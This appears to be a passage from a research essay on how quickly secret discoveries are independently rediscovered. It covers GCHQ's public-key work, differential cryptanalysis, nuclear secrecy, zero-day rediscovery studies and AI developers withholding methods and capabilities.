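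*Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, a history by van Oorschot, gives the other dates. Whitfield Diffie thought of public-key encryption in May 1975, and Martin Hellman of Stanford found the key exchange in May 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman invented RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in April 1977.

GCHQ was therefore five years and four months ahead on the basic idea, or a little under five years if Merkle's proposal counts. It was three years and five months ahead on RSA. The key exchange is harder to date. Williamson's report on it came three months after Hellman's discovery, so going by the documents alone, GCHQ was behind. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of the method much earlier. But Williamson thought of it after the January 1974 report, so GCHQ's lead was at most about two years and four months.

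Once outsiders had the basic idea, they moved faster than GCHQ. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took 23 to get from Diffie's idea to RSA. Diffie and Hellman probably helped by publishing the problem for anyone to solve, whereas Ellis could only ask people with a security clearance.

Outsiders also discovered digital signatures, which GCHQ had missed. A person signs a message with their private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Diffie thought of this at the same time as public-key encryption, but van Oorschot found no suggestion of it in the GCHQ reports. Van Oorschot also repeats Diffie's claim that Ellis's 1970 report gives no sign that public-key encryption could be used to distribute keys. This seems mistaken, because Ellis named remote key setting as "one very profitable use" of such a system.

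The British government did not disclose GCHQ's work until 1997. The official secret lasted 27 years, but GCHQ had the idea to itself for only about five. Diffie heard some details around 1980, too late to have influenced his own discovery. But the Americans influenced one another. An acquaintance had told Diffie about Merkle's interest in the problem before May 1975, and RSA answered a question that Diffie and Hellman had published. The three matches are therefore closer to one independent rediscovery than to three.

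### Differential cryptanalysis and the SHA revision

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences occur more often than they would by chance, and the attacker uses them to work out parts of the machine's secret key.

A team at IBM knew the technique by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US national standard from 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the team, explains that they designed parts of the cipher to resist the technique. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the company had concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique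 and make the United States lose an advantage over other countries.

The technique became public gradually. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a simple version of a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began to investigate. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break a version of DES with only eight of its sixteen rounds of scrambling in minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on the full cipher needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages, so IBM's precautions had worked.

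IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis about 14 years before Biham and Shamir began their work on it and 16 years before they published. The NSA may have known the technique before IBM did, which would make its lead longer.

A shortage of outside researchers probably explains some of this. Van Oorschot notes that the public had little technical literature on cryptography before Diffie and Hellman's papers. But the same small community matched Ellis's idea within about five years, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Merkle and Diffie had set out to solve a problem they could state clearly, while no outsider knew that a general method of attacking ciphers existed.

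The next gap was much shorter. In 1993 the US standards agency NIST issued SHA, a hash function that the NSA had designed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone who can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, may be able to swap one file for the other without detection.

In 1995 NIST replaced SHA with a version that had one extra operation, but gave no details of what was wrong with the original. Three years later, Chabaud and Joux published an attack in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* that could find a collision in the original in about 2^61 steps, compared with about 2^80 for trying files at random. The same approach gave no advantage against the revised version, which they considered strong evidence that the change had made SHA more secure. Xiaoyun Wang, a Chinese mathematician, had found a similar attack in 1997.

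If the NSA made the change because of a similar attack, its lead was two or three years. But outsiders had considerable help, because they could compare the two versions, see which operation the NSA had added and work out what it might protect against. Chabaud and Joux also worked for a French military electronics centre. It let them publish, but another military laboratory might have kept the attack secret, which would have made the NSA's lead look longer than it was.

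### Fission in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to terrible weapons. The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made this much more likely, because a chain reaction would be possible if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" when Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results quiet.

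By mid-March 1939, Szilard, Fermi and others at Columbia University had found that each fission releases neutrons, probably about two. They sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, then asked it to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had just published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Szilard's friends cabled the group to ask it to withhold its results too. Joliot refused, partly because he doubted that everyone else would keep to the agreement. On 7 April his group sent off its own estimate of three or four neutrons per fission.

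Columbia's unpublished number had therefore given it a three-week lead. The French estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments. According to Weart, Columbia and Paris were the only groups doing this kind of experiment at the time, so a secret can end quickly even when only one other group is doing the same kind of work.

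Szilard had more success in keeping a result secret in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether it was suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen but could never get enough of it. Publishing Fermi and Anderson's result might well have corrected the Germans' mistake.

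That May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that the element now called plutonium existed and would be important for nuclear energy. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker set out an idea much like Turner's in a secret German report. Turner's lead was therefore about two months, although the Berkeley paper may have given the Germans a hint.

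Other physicists protested about the Berkeley paper. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Soviet scientists had copied the American design with the help of spies, so this was not a rediscovery. One of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the wartime project. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) report in *The H-Bomb* that his information is thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without him, then, the gap might have been five or six years.

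Historians still disagree about the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union was about three years behind the United States in both the idea and the test. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of the staged design used in all modern hydrogen bombs in the spring of 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) dates the first known Soviet record of a similar idea to January 1954. A successful Soviet test followed in November 1955.

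Wellerstein and Geist think Soviet scientists came up with the idea on their own. The scientists had spent years on a less powerful kind of bomb, which they tested in August 1953, and the January 1954 memo describes the new idea as a way to improve it. Even after their new bomb worked, they were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would probably have claimed credit for the idea if they could. Doing so would have embarrassed Andrei Sakharov, the physicist most closely associated with the bomb, who later became a leading dissident.

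Hirsch and Mathews suggested another route, through the radioactive debris that each atmospheric test spread, from which a skilled laboratory could learn something about the weapon. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told them that the Soviet Union had probably learned from the American test this way, but that he couldn't prove it. In 1952 he had written that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Sakharov's memoirs suggest otherwise. He recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the American test, hoping to find traces of it, but a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain.

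Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* compares two versions of the spy theory with the possibility that Sakharov worked out the idea alone. Fuchs had given the Soviet Union one of the key concepts in 1948, and someone may have remembered it in 1954, or a later spy may have supplied a hint. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, argued for a later spy in a book with Danny Stillman, but historians called their case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the idea came too suddenly to be entirely home-grown.

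The historian writing in *Scientific American* thinks Sakharov had the idea himself, and that his colleague Yakov Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's report. Zeldovich had evidently studied that report in 1948 without seeing the idea's value. The leak alone is unlikely to have produced the bomb, since the Soviet Union had the information for almost six years before anyone used it.

The American discovery may not have been wholly independent either. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, passes on a story from Arnold Kramish, who had worked on intelligence about the Soviet programme. Kramish gave Ulam a report on some Soviet experiments shortly before the 1951 breakthrough, and firmly believed that the report had prompted Ulam's idea.

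Britain first tested a successful weapon of this kind in November 1957. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had found the central idea by studying debris that the United States had shared with them from the Soviet test of 1955. His account is second-hand, since he heard it from the British in 1960, but he said he knew it to be true.

China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and France in August 1968, about 15 and 16 years after the first American test. China took only 32 months from its first atomic bomb, and France took eight and a half years. Bethe thought the French had been worse at collecting test debris, and called the Chinese success "a puzzle to which I have no solution". By some French accounts, a British hint in 1967 confirmed that France's scientists were on the right track. The long gaps are weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find, because neither country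 had even an atomic bomb until the 1960s.

### Silence and success as clues

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his 1940 discovery about fission. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter may not have made much difference.

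Even people who knew no physics could see that physicists were publishing less. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little non-secret research remained. Breit's committee could keep particular results from German and Soviet scientists, but it could not stop them from noticing that a whole subject had disappeared from the journals. Withholding a single number, as Fermi did with carbon, attracts much less attention.

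Outsiders can also misread secrecy. Because IBM refused to explain the design of DES, many people suspected that it contained a deliberate weakness, but the company was hiding a strength. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules by studying the published cipher, but the technique behind them stayed secret for years.

A successful weapon is a stronger clue than silence because it proves that the problem can be solved. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth report, an official account of the bomb project. By early 1946, a group of physicists in Philadelphia had used it and the open literature to write a book on the physics of the bomb. In the preface, quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they insisted that any physicist in any country could have done the same. But a country that understood the physics could still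 be far from having the factories to build a bomb.

Some American officials saw this problem before the 1952 hydrogen bomb test. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, urged the secretary of state to postpone the test. He had led a panel that learned a good deal about how the first Soviet atomic bomb was made by examining evidence from its test. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later thought it "very probable" that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come much later if the United States had not tested its own.

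GCHQ could keep Ellis's idea for public-key encryption in a file without anyone outside noticing. This makes it a cleaner test of rediscovery than the hydrogen bomb, because the bomb's Soviet designers at least knew that someone had succeeded.

### What can a handful of cases support?

The table lists the gaps in order of each subject's first date. The dates for Britain, China and France are test dates, because it is less certain when their scientists had the idea.

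| Finding | Known in secret | Found outside | Gap | Help from the first discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission | Columbia, March 1939 | Paris, April 1939 | 3 weeks | None known |
| Hydrogen bomb, idea | US, spring 1951 | USSR, January 1954 | Nearly 3 years | Disputed |
| Hydrogen bomb, test | US, November 1952 | Britain, November 1957 | 5 years | Soviet debris, by Bethe's account |
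| | | China, June 1967 | 14 years 7 months | Unknown |
| | | France, August 1968 | 15 years 9 months | A British hint, by some accounts |
| Public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months | None known |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | None known |
| Key exchange | Williamson, between 1974 and 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | At most 2 years 4 months | None known |
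| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988 | About 14 years | Possibly the design of DES |
| Flaw in SHA | NSA, by 1995 | Wang, 1997 | About 2 years | The revised standard |

Counting only the first outsider for each subject, and treating public-key cryptography as one case, leaves five gaps totaling about 24 years. That is about 0.21 rediscoveries a year, which gives a median delay of a little over three years. Clancy's illustrative rate for important papers gives a median about twice as long, 6.6 years.

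That calculation leaves out secret discoveries that outsiders have not yet matched. If there were five such discoveries, each still unmatched after 30 years, they would add 150 years of waiting and no rediscoveries. The rate would then fall to about 0.03 a year, and the median delay would rise to 24 years. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many unmatched discoveries there are.

Governments' secrecy rules make this gap in the evidence worse. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly has no further benefit, and one obvious reason it might have none is that outsiders have found the secret too. Coppersmith explained the design of DES four years after differential cryptanalysis became public. Shamir then challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack since. Coppersmith chose not to answer, according to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography,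 Second Edition*.

Other missing cases would make the gaps shorter. A Soviet or Chinese codebreaker who discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980 would have had good reason to keep it secret. The 14 years in the table therefore measure the time until someone found and published the technique, and a rival government could have had it much sooner.

Five cases can't establish a rate, but they can rule out some simple assumptions. Columbia had only one rival and led it by three weeks, so having few competitors does not make a secret safe. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for well over a decade, even though anyone could study a cipher designed to resist it. Outsiders can therefore take a long time to match an important finding even when a clue to it has been published.

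## How quickly are withheld software flaws found again?

Software flaws provide a much larger sample than ciphers and bombs. Programs contain many flaws, and some people keep the ones they find secret because a flaw unknown to the software's maker can be a way into every computer running the program. These discoveries are also easier to date because finders keep logs and makers announce their fixes. People do rediscover flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw that could expose the secret keys of websites using the OpenSSL encryption library, had been in the code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014.

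A zero-day is a flaw with no published fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The two main studies of how often others find the same zero-day appeared in 2017. Their data predate the use of AI tools to search code at scale, so the rates they report may be too low for flaws withheld today.

### A private stock of 207 exploits

In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined the records of a private research group, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and usually showed when BUSBY had found each flaw. Three analysts searched the public record, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, to learn whether and when an outsider had made it public.

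By March 2016 outsiders had published 75 of the flaws. BUSBY had disclosed another eight, in some cases because it expected someone else to find them soon. Ablon and Bogart include both groups in their 40 percent total for the whole period, so that figure slightly overstates rediscovery. Programmers had removed another 21 flaws from the latest versions of programs while rewriting code for other reasons. Such a flaw may still be secret, but it works only against people who haven't updated.

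Ablon and Bogart estimated how long the flaws stayed secret using the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or published by an outsider, which excludes BUSBY's own disclosures. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The 9.53-year figure is shaky because only three flaws were still under observation after nine years. When an outsider published one of those three, the estimated share still secret fell from 33 to 20 percent.

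The 127 flaws had a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. About half were still secret when the study ended, so to project how long those would last, Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant rate of rediscovery, which they estimated at 0.145 a year.

None of the features tested, including the type of flaw and the operating system, reliably predicted a long life. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, lasted about as long as flaws in closed-source ones. But 127 cases may be too few to reveal a real difference.

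### Why do 6.9 years and 5.7 percent disagree?

Ablon and Bogart's other main finding is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. Under the usual conversion, that implies a mean life of 17 years and a median of almost 12, more than twice the figures above. The two findings come from the same records but measure different things.

Ablon and Bogart arrived at the 5.7 percent by imagining an owner who checks the stockpile once a year and throws out every flaw that has become public. The figure is the median of the shares thrown out each year. It is lower because the stockpile included flaws that BUSBY had found shortly before the check, which had hardly had time to become public, and flaws in discontinued products, which would never be fixed.

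Someone who has just found a flaw needs to know how the risk of someone else finding it varies with the flaw's age. They can work this out from the study's survival estimates for the 127 flaws.

| Year since BUSBY found the flaw | Still secret at the start | Share of those published by outsiders during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 21% |
| 2nd | 79% | 10% |
| 3rd | 71% | 11% |
| 4th | 63% | 8% |
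| 5th | 58% | 14% |
| 6th | 50% | 10% |

Secrets were about twice as likely to end in their first year as in a later one, as one would expect if some flaws are easier to find than others. Ablon and Bogart treated the rate as constant because their yearly estimates were very uncertain. But at a constant rate of 0.145 a year, only about 14 percent of the secrets would have ended in the first year, rather than the actual 21 percent.

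Even 0.145 may be too high as an average. It comes from 63 rediscoveries in about 434 years of secrecy, the total time that the 127 flaws stayed secret. Ablon and Bogart excluded 34 flaws in rewritten or discontinued code, and BUSBY's data lacked another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Most of these had probably escaped rediscovery. If the 34 had each stayed secret for five years, including them would lower the rate to about 0.10 and raise the median delay from 4.8 years to 6.6, the same as in Clancy's illustration for important papers. However, the analysts couldn't count outsiders who found a flaw and told nobody, which biases the rate downward.

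### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug reports instead of a private stockpile. It counted how many serious flaws in four widely used products had at least two independent reporters. Earlier estimates of the share found again had ranged from about 1 to 9 percent.

The first published version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws, and Herr and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20 percent were found at least twice within a year. The security researcher Dave Aitel checked the data and objected on his blog, CyberSecPolitics (2017), that many of the duplicates came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into software until it crashes. For the Chrome browser, he found the same fuzzer hitting the same bug repeatedly. Most of the Android duplicates he examined involved a single media library. He wrote that 5 percent a year matched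 the experience of people who search for flaws, but that 20 percent would make them suspect the data.

In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that they had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates. Many of these duplicates came from Google's automated testing, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome reports by hand and issued a revision with lower figures in October 2017.

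| Product | Serious flaws | With a second independent report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revised count still includes cases in which Google's fuzzer and an outside person found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues argue that these cases belong because attackers can use fuzzers too. That seems right for a study of secrecy, since a secret is no safer when a rival finds it with a machine. Before the October revision appeared, Aitel had written in a second post on CyberSecPolitics that even 15 percent could not be right, and that no single percentage was likely to describe the problem.

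These shares are not really yearly rates, because counting starts when the first finder reports the flaw to the software's maker and effectively stops when the maker announces a fix. After that, there is little reason to report the flaw again. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second report within a month, 9.5 percent within three months and 10.2 percent within a year. Rediscovery may have slowed because the easy flaws ran out, or it may only appear to have slowed because fixes removed the reason to report.

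The difference matters for a secret flaw that nobody fixes. If the rate from Chrome's first month continued, the median delay before rediscovery would be about ten months, while treating the 10.8 percent as a yearly rate gives six years. The gap is even larger for OpenSSL. Someone connected with the project told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may fix a flaw in as little as seven days. If every OpenSSL flaw had only a week to be reported a second time, 3.5 percent would imply a median delay of four to five months, compared with 19 years if it is a yearly rate. Neither figure deserves much trust, because there were only two duplicates and the project's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

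### How far apart are the two studies?

Herr and colleagues thought the gap between their rediscovery rates of 10.8 to 21.9 percent and RAND's 5.7 percent was striking. Converting the rates to median delays makes the gap look much smaller.

| Figure | Chance per year | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly check of a stockpile | 5.8% | 11.7 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, constant rate | 13.5% | 4.8 years |
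| Ablon and Bogart, if the first-year rate continued | 21% | 2.9 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | 5.1 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 6.1 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 2.8 years |

The close match between 13.5 and 12.7 percent is partly luck, because the conversions treat the shares from Herr and colleagues as yearly. More second reports would probably have arrived if the software makers had left the flaws unfixed for a full year.

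The flaws also differed. BUSBY chose flaws useful for breaking into computers, while the bug reports include many that aren't enough on their own for an attack. Some groups that build exploits avoid automated tools and read the code by hand, which can uncover flaws that fuzzers miss. One such team told Ablon and Bogart that outsiders found fewer than one of its flaws a year.

How heavily people search each product probably matters as well. Chrome, Firefox and Android attract researchers seeking the rewards that makers pay for reported flaws. BUSBY's exploits covered products from 64 makers, most of which had only one or two exploits in the collection. Even in a popular product, attention can shift suddenly. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. Outsiders had published flaws very close to 24 of BUSBY's, and at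 least 13 of those 24 were themselves public by 2016. A withheld flaw may therefore be fairly safe for years and then become much easier to find once someone publishes a flaw near it. For the same reason, some of the second reports that Herr and colleagues counted may not have been fully independent.

Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that people rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws, but 28.1 percent of those in the second of its five severity tiers. The evidence from proteins showed the opposite pattern, with important problems attracting more rivals. One explanation is that someone searching code, unlike a biologist choosing a protein, can't aim for an important target without knowing where it is. Severe flaws may also be harder to find. In either case, a flaw's value is a poor guide to how soon a rival will find it.

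Both studies have limits that more careful counting wouldn't remove. Herr and colleagues object that nobody else can check RAND's data, and that it is unclear how well one private group represents an intelligence agency. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about foreign agencies and criminals finding flaws and using them quietly. Neither study can show whether those rivals find more of the withheld flaws than the public does, because they want the same kind of access as the government, or fewer, because they have different targets.

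### Should a government keep a flaw or disclose it?

American officials make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the value of exploiting a flaw against the benefit of having the software's maker fix it. According to Clary, the government first revealed that the process existed after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed. In 2014 Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions officials consider. They include how widely people use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

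A rediscovery rate can help answer the last two questions on Daniel's list, which has no formula. At a rate of 0.145 a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw is about 4 percent in three months, 14 percent in a year and 52 percent in five years. Using a flaw briefly is therefore much less risky than keeping it indefinitely.

Whether a government should keep a flaw secret can depend on which rediscovery rate it uses. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth $20 million a year, and a rival who found it would cause $300 million of damage. If outsiders have a 5.8 percent chance of finding it in a year, the expected damage is about $17 million and the government should keep the flaw secret. At 13.5 percent, the expected damage is about $40 million and the government should disclose it. This assumes that every rediscoverer is hostile. If most would report the flaw to its maker, the case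 for secrecy is stronger.

People drew opposite conclusions from the two studies. Based on RAND's numbers, Clary thought the process might be working well even if it led to few disclosures. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rediscovery rate was as high as his team's July figures, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. The July paper also suggested that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier withdrew that claim, which relied on an outside guess at the size of the NSA's stock and on the assumption that its flaws resembled those in their data.

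A little direct evidence about the NSA's stock comes from the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked some of the agency's hacking tools, which used five serious flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, someone else had already discovered one of the five, and the software's maker had fixed it. They warn against reading this as a rate of 20 percent, because nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the stock. Officials who considered only the chance of rediscovery would have missed the danger of a leak, which in this case made possible WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

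Ablon and Bogart note that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that each flaw is very hard to find or that the software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one does little to protect users, which is an argument for keeping it secret. But keeping it secret also denies rivals little, because they can break into the same program through a different flaw. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A particular flaw could therefore stay secret for seven years while rivals had another way into the same software.

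## How long have AI developers kept methods and capabilities to themselves?

As with undisclosed software flaws, a rival often doesn't need the exact thing an AI developer is hiding. Developers may withhold a research idea, a training recipe, a model's weights or access to a capability, and independent rediscovery affects each differently.

### Ideas, recipes, weights and access

One research idea, for example, is that rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it to reason at length. Outsiders can rediscover such an idea, as Diffie rediscovered Ellis's, and it is then no longer secret.

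A training recipe is everything a team needs to turn ideas into a working model, including the data, the code and many small choices. Two teams are unlikely to arrive at the same recipe, but a rival only needs one that works about as well. Even developers who give their models away usually keep the recipe to themselves. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their data and code, and uses "open weights" for models that people can only download and run.

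Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A rival can train a different model that does the same work, but it will never arrive at the same numbers independently, so outsiders can get them only through a leak, a theft or a release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online.

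A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and decide who may use the model and for what. These restrictions remain after rediscovery, but they become less useful once another developer offers a comparable model on easier terms.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August.

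OpenAI withheld the full weights, the training code and the data, but its paper described the model's design and how the team had collected the training text. The design was mostly an enlarged version of an earlier one, and the text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes.

On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own full-size version. They had rebuilt the data set from OpenAI's description and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it free. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they reported.

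OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, 75 days after the replication, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The replication may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI had planned from the start to release the model in stages.

The 189 days measure how long it took someone to follow a published description and share the result. Others could have done it sooner. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a full-size copy. He decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others, and it turned out to be weaker than the original. If it had been as good, the capability would have existed outside OpenAI for months without being publicly available.

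### o1 and its followers

OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, the first widely available model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Paying customers could use a preview from 12 September 2024, but OpenAI kept the weights and method to itself. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

The announcement still revealed a good deal to rivals. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Its graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think, and it published a few complete chains of reasoning as examples.

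Much of the rest was in published papers. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better at mathematics when they work step by step, and that a model can improve by training on its own successful solutions. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it would later use to match o1. But outsiders didn't know what OpenAI rewarded its model for during training. Many guessed that a second model graded each step, or that the system searched through a tree of possible solutions.

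On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for the finished version of o1. Moonshot reported 77.5 percent for Kimi k1.5. Both companies had found that rewarding correct final answers was enough to get most of the improvement, without a step-by-step grader or a tree search. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a description of the method, so other developers could use it too.

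The two companies may also have learned from OpenAI's models directly. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

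Distillation is unlikely to explain the main result. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so rivals could not collect it directly. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of long reasoning, and reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the same competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. This is good evidence that DeepSeek found a working method itself, although it knew from OpenAI that one existed.

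R1 and Kimi k1.5 arrived 130 days after the o1 announcement, but OpenAI had the idea before it announced o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, the internal name for what became o1. Outsiders can't tell how much of the method existed in 2023, but if Q* already used the central idea, OpenAI kept it from its rivals for at least 14 months.

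### Who matched Claude Mythos Preview, and when?

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted access to the capability itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the most useful comparisons because it gave models from different developers the same tasks.

One of these tasks is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

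On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Willison (2026) pointed out that day that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested GPT-5.5 in 23 days, so it must have been working on the model before it heard about Mythos Preview. The two companies therefore nearly tied, like the structural biologists who finished work on the same protein within weeks of each other.

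However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" twice as often and also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the newer version was the one Anthropic had given to its selected partners in April.

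| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, early version | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| "The Last Ones", early version | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones", newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", newer version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, April version | 165 | 162 |

The percentages in the table come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5's score on "The Last Ones" rose from 2 to 3 out of ten between AISI's two reports, which shows how rough such a count is. The difference between six successes and three could easily be luck.

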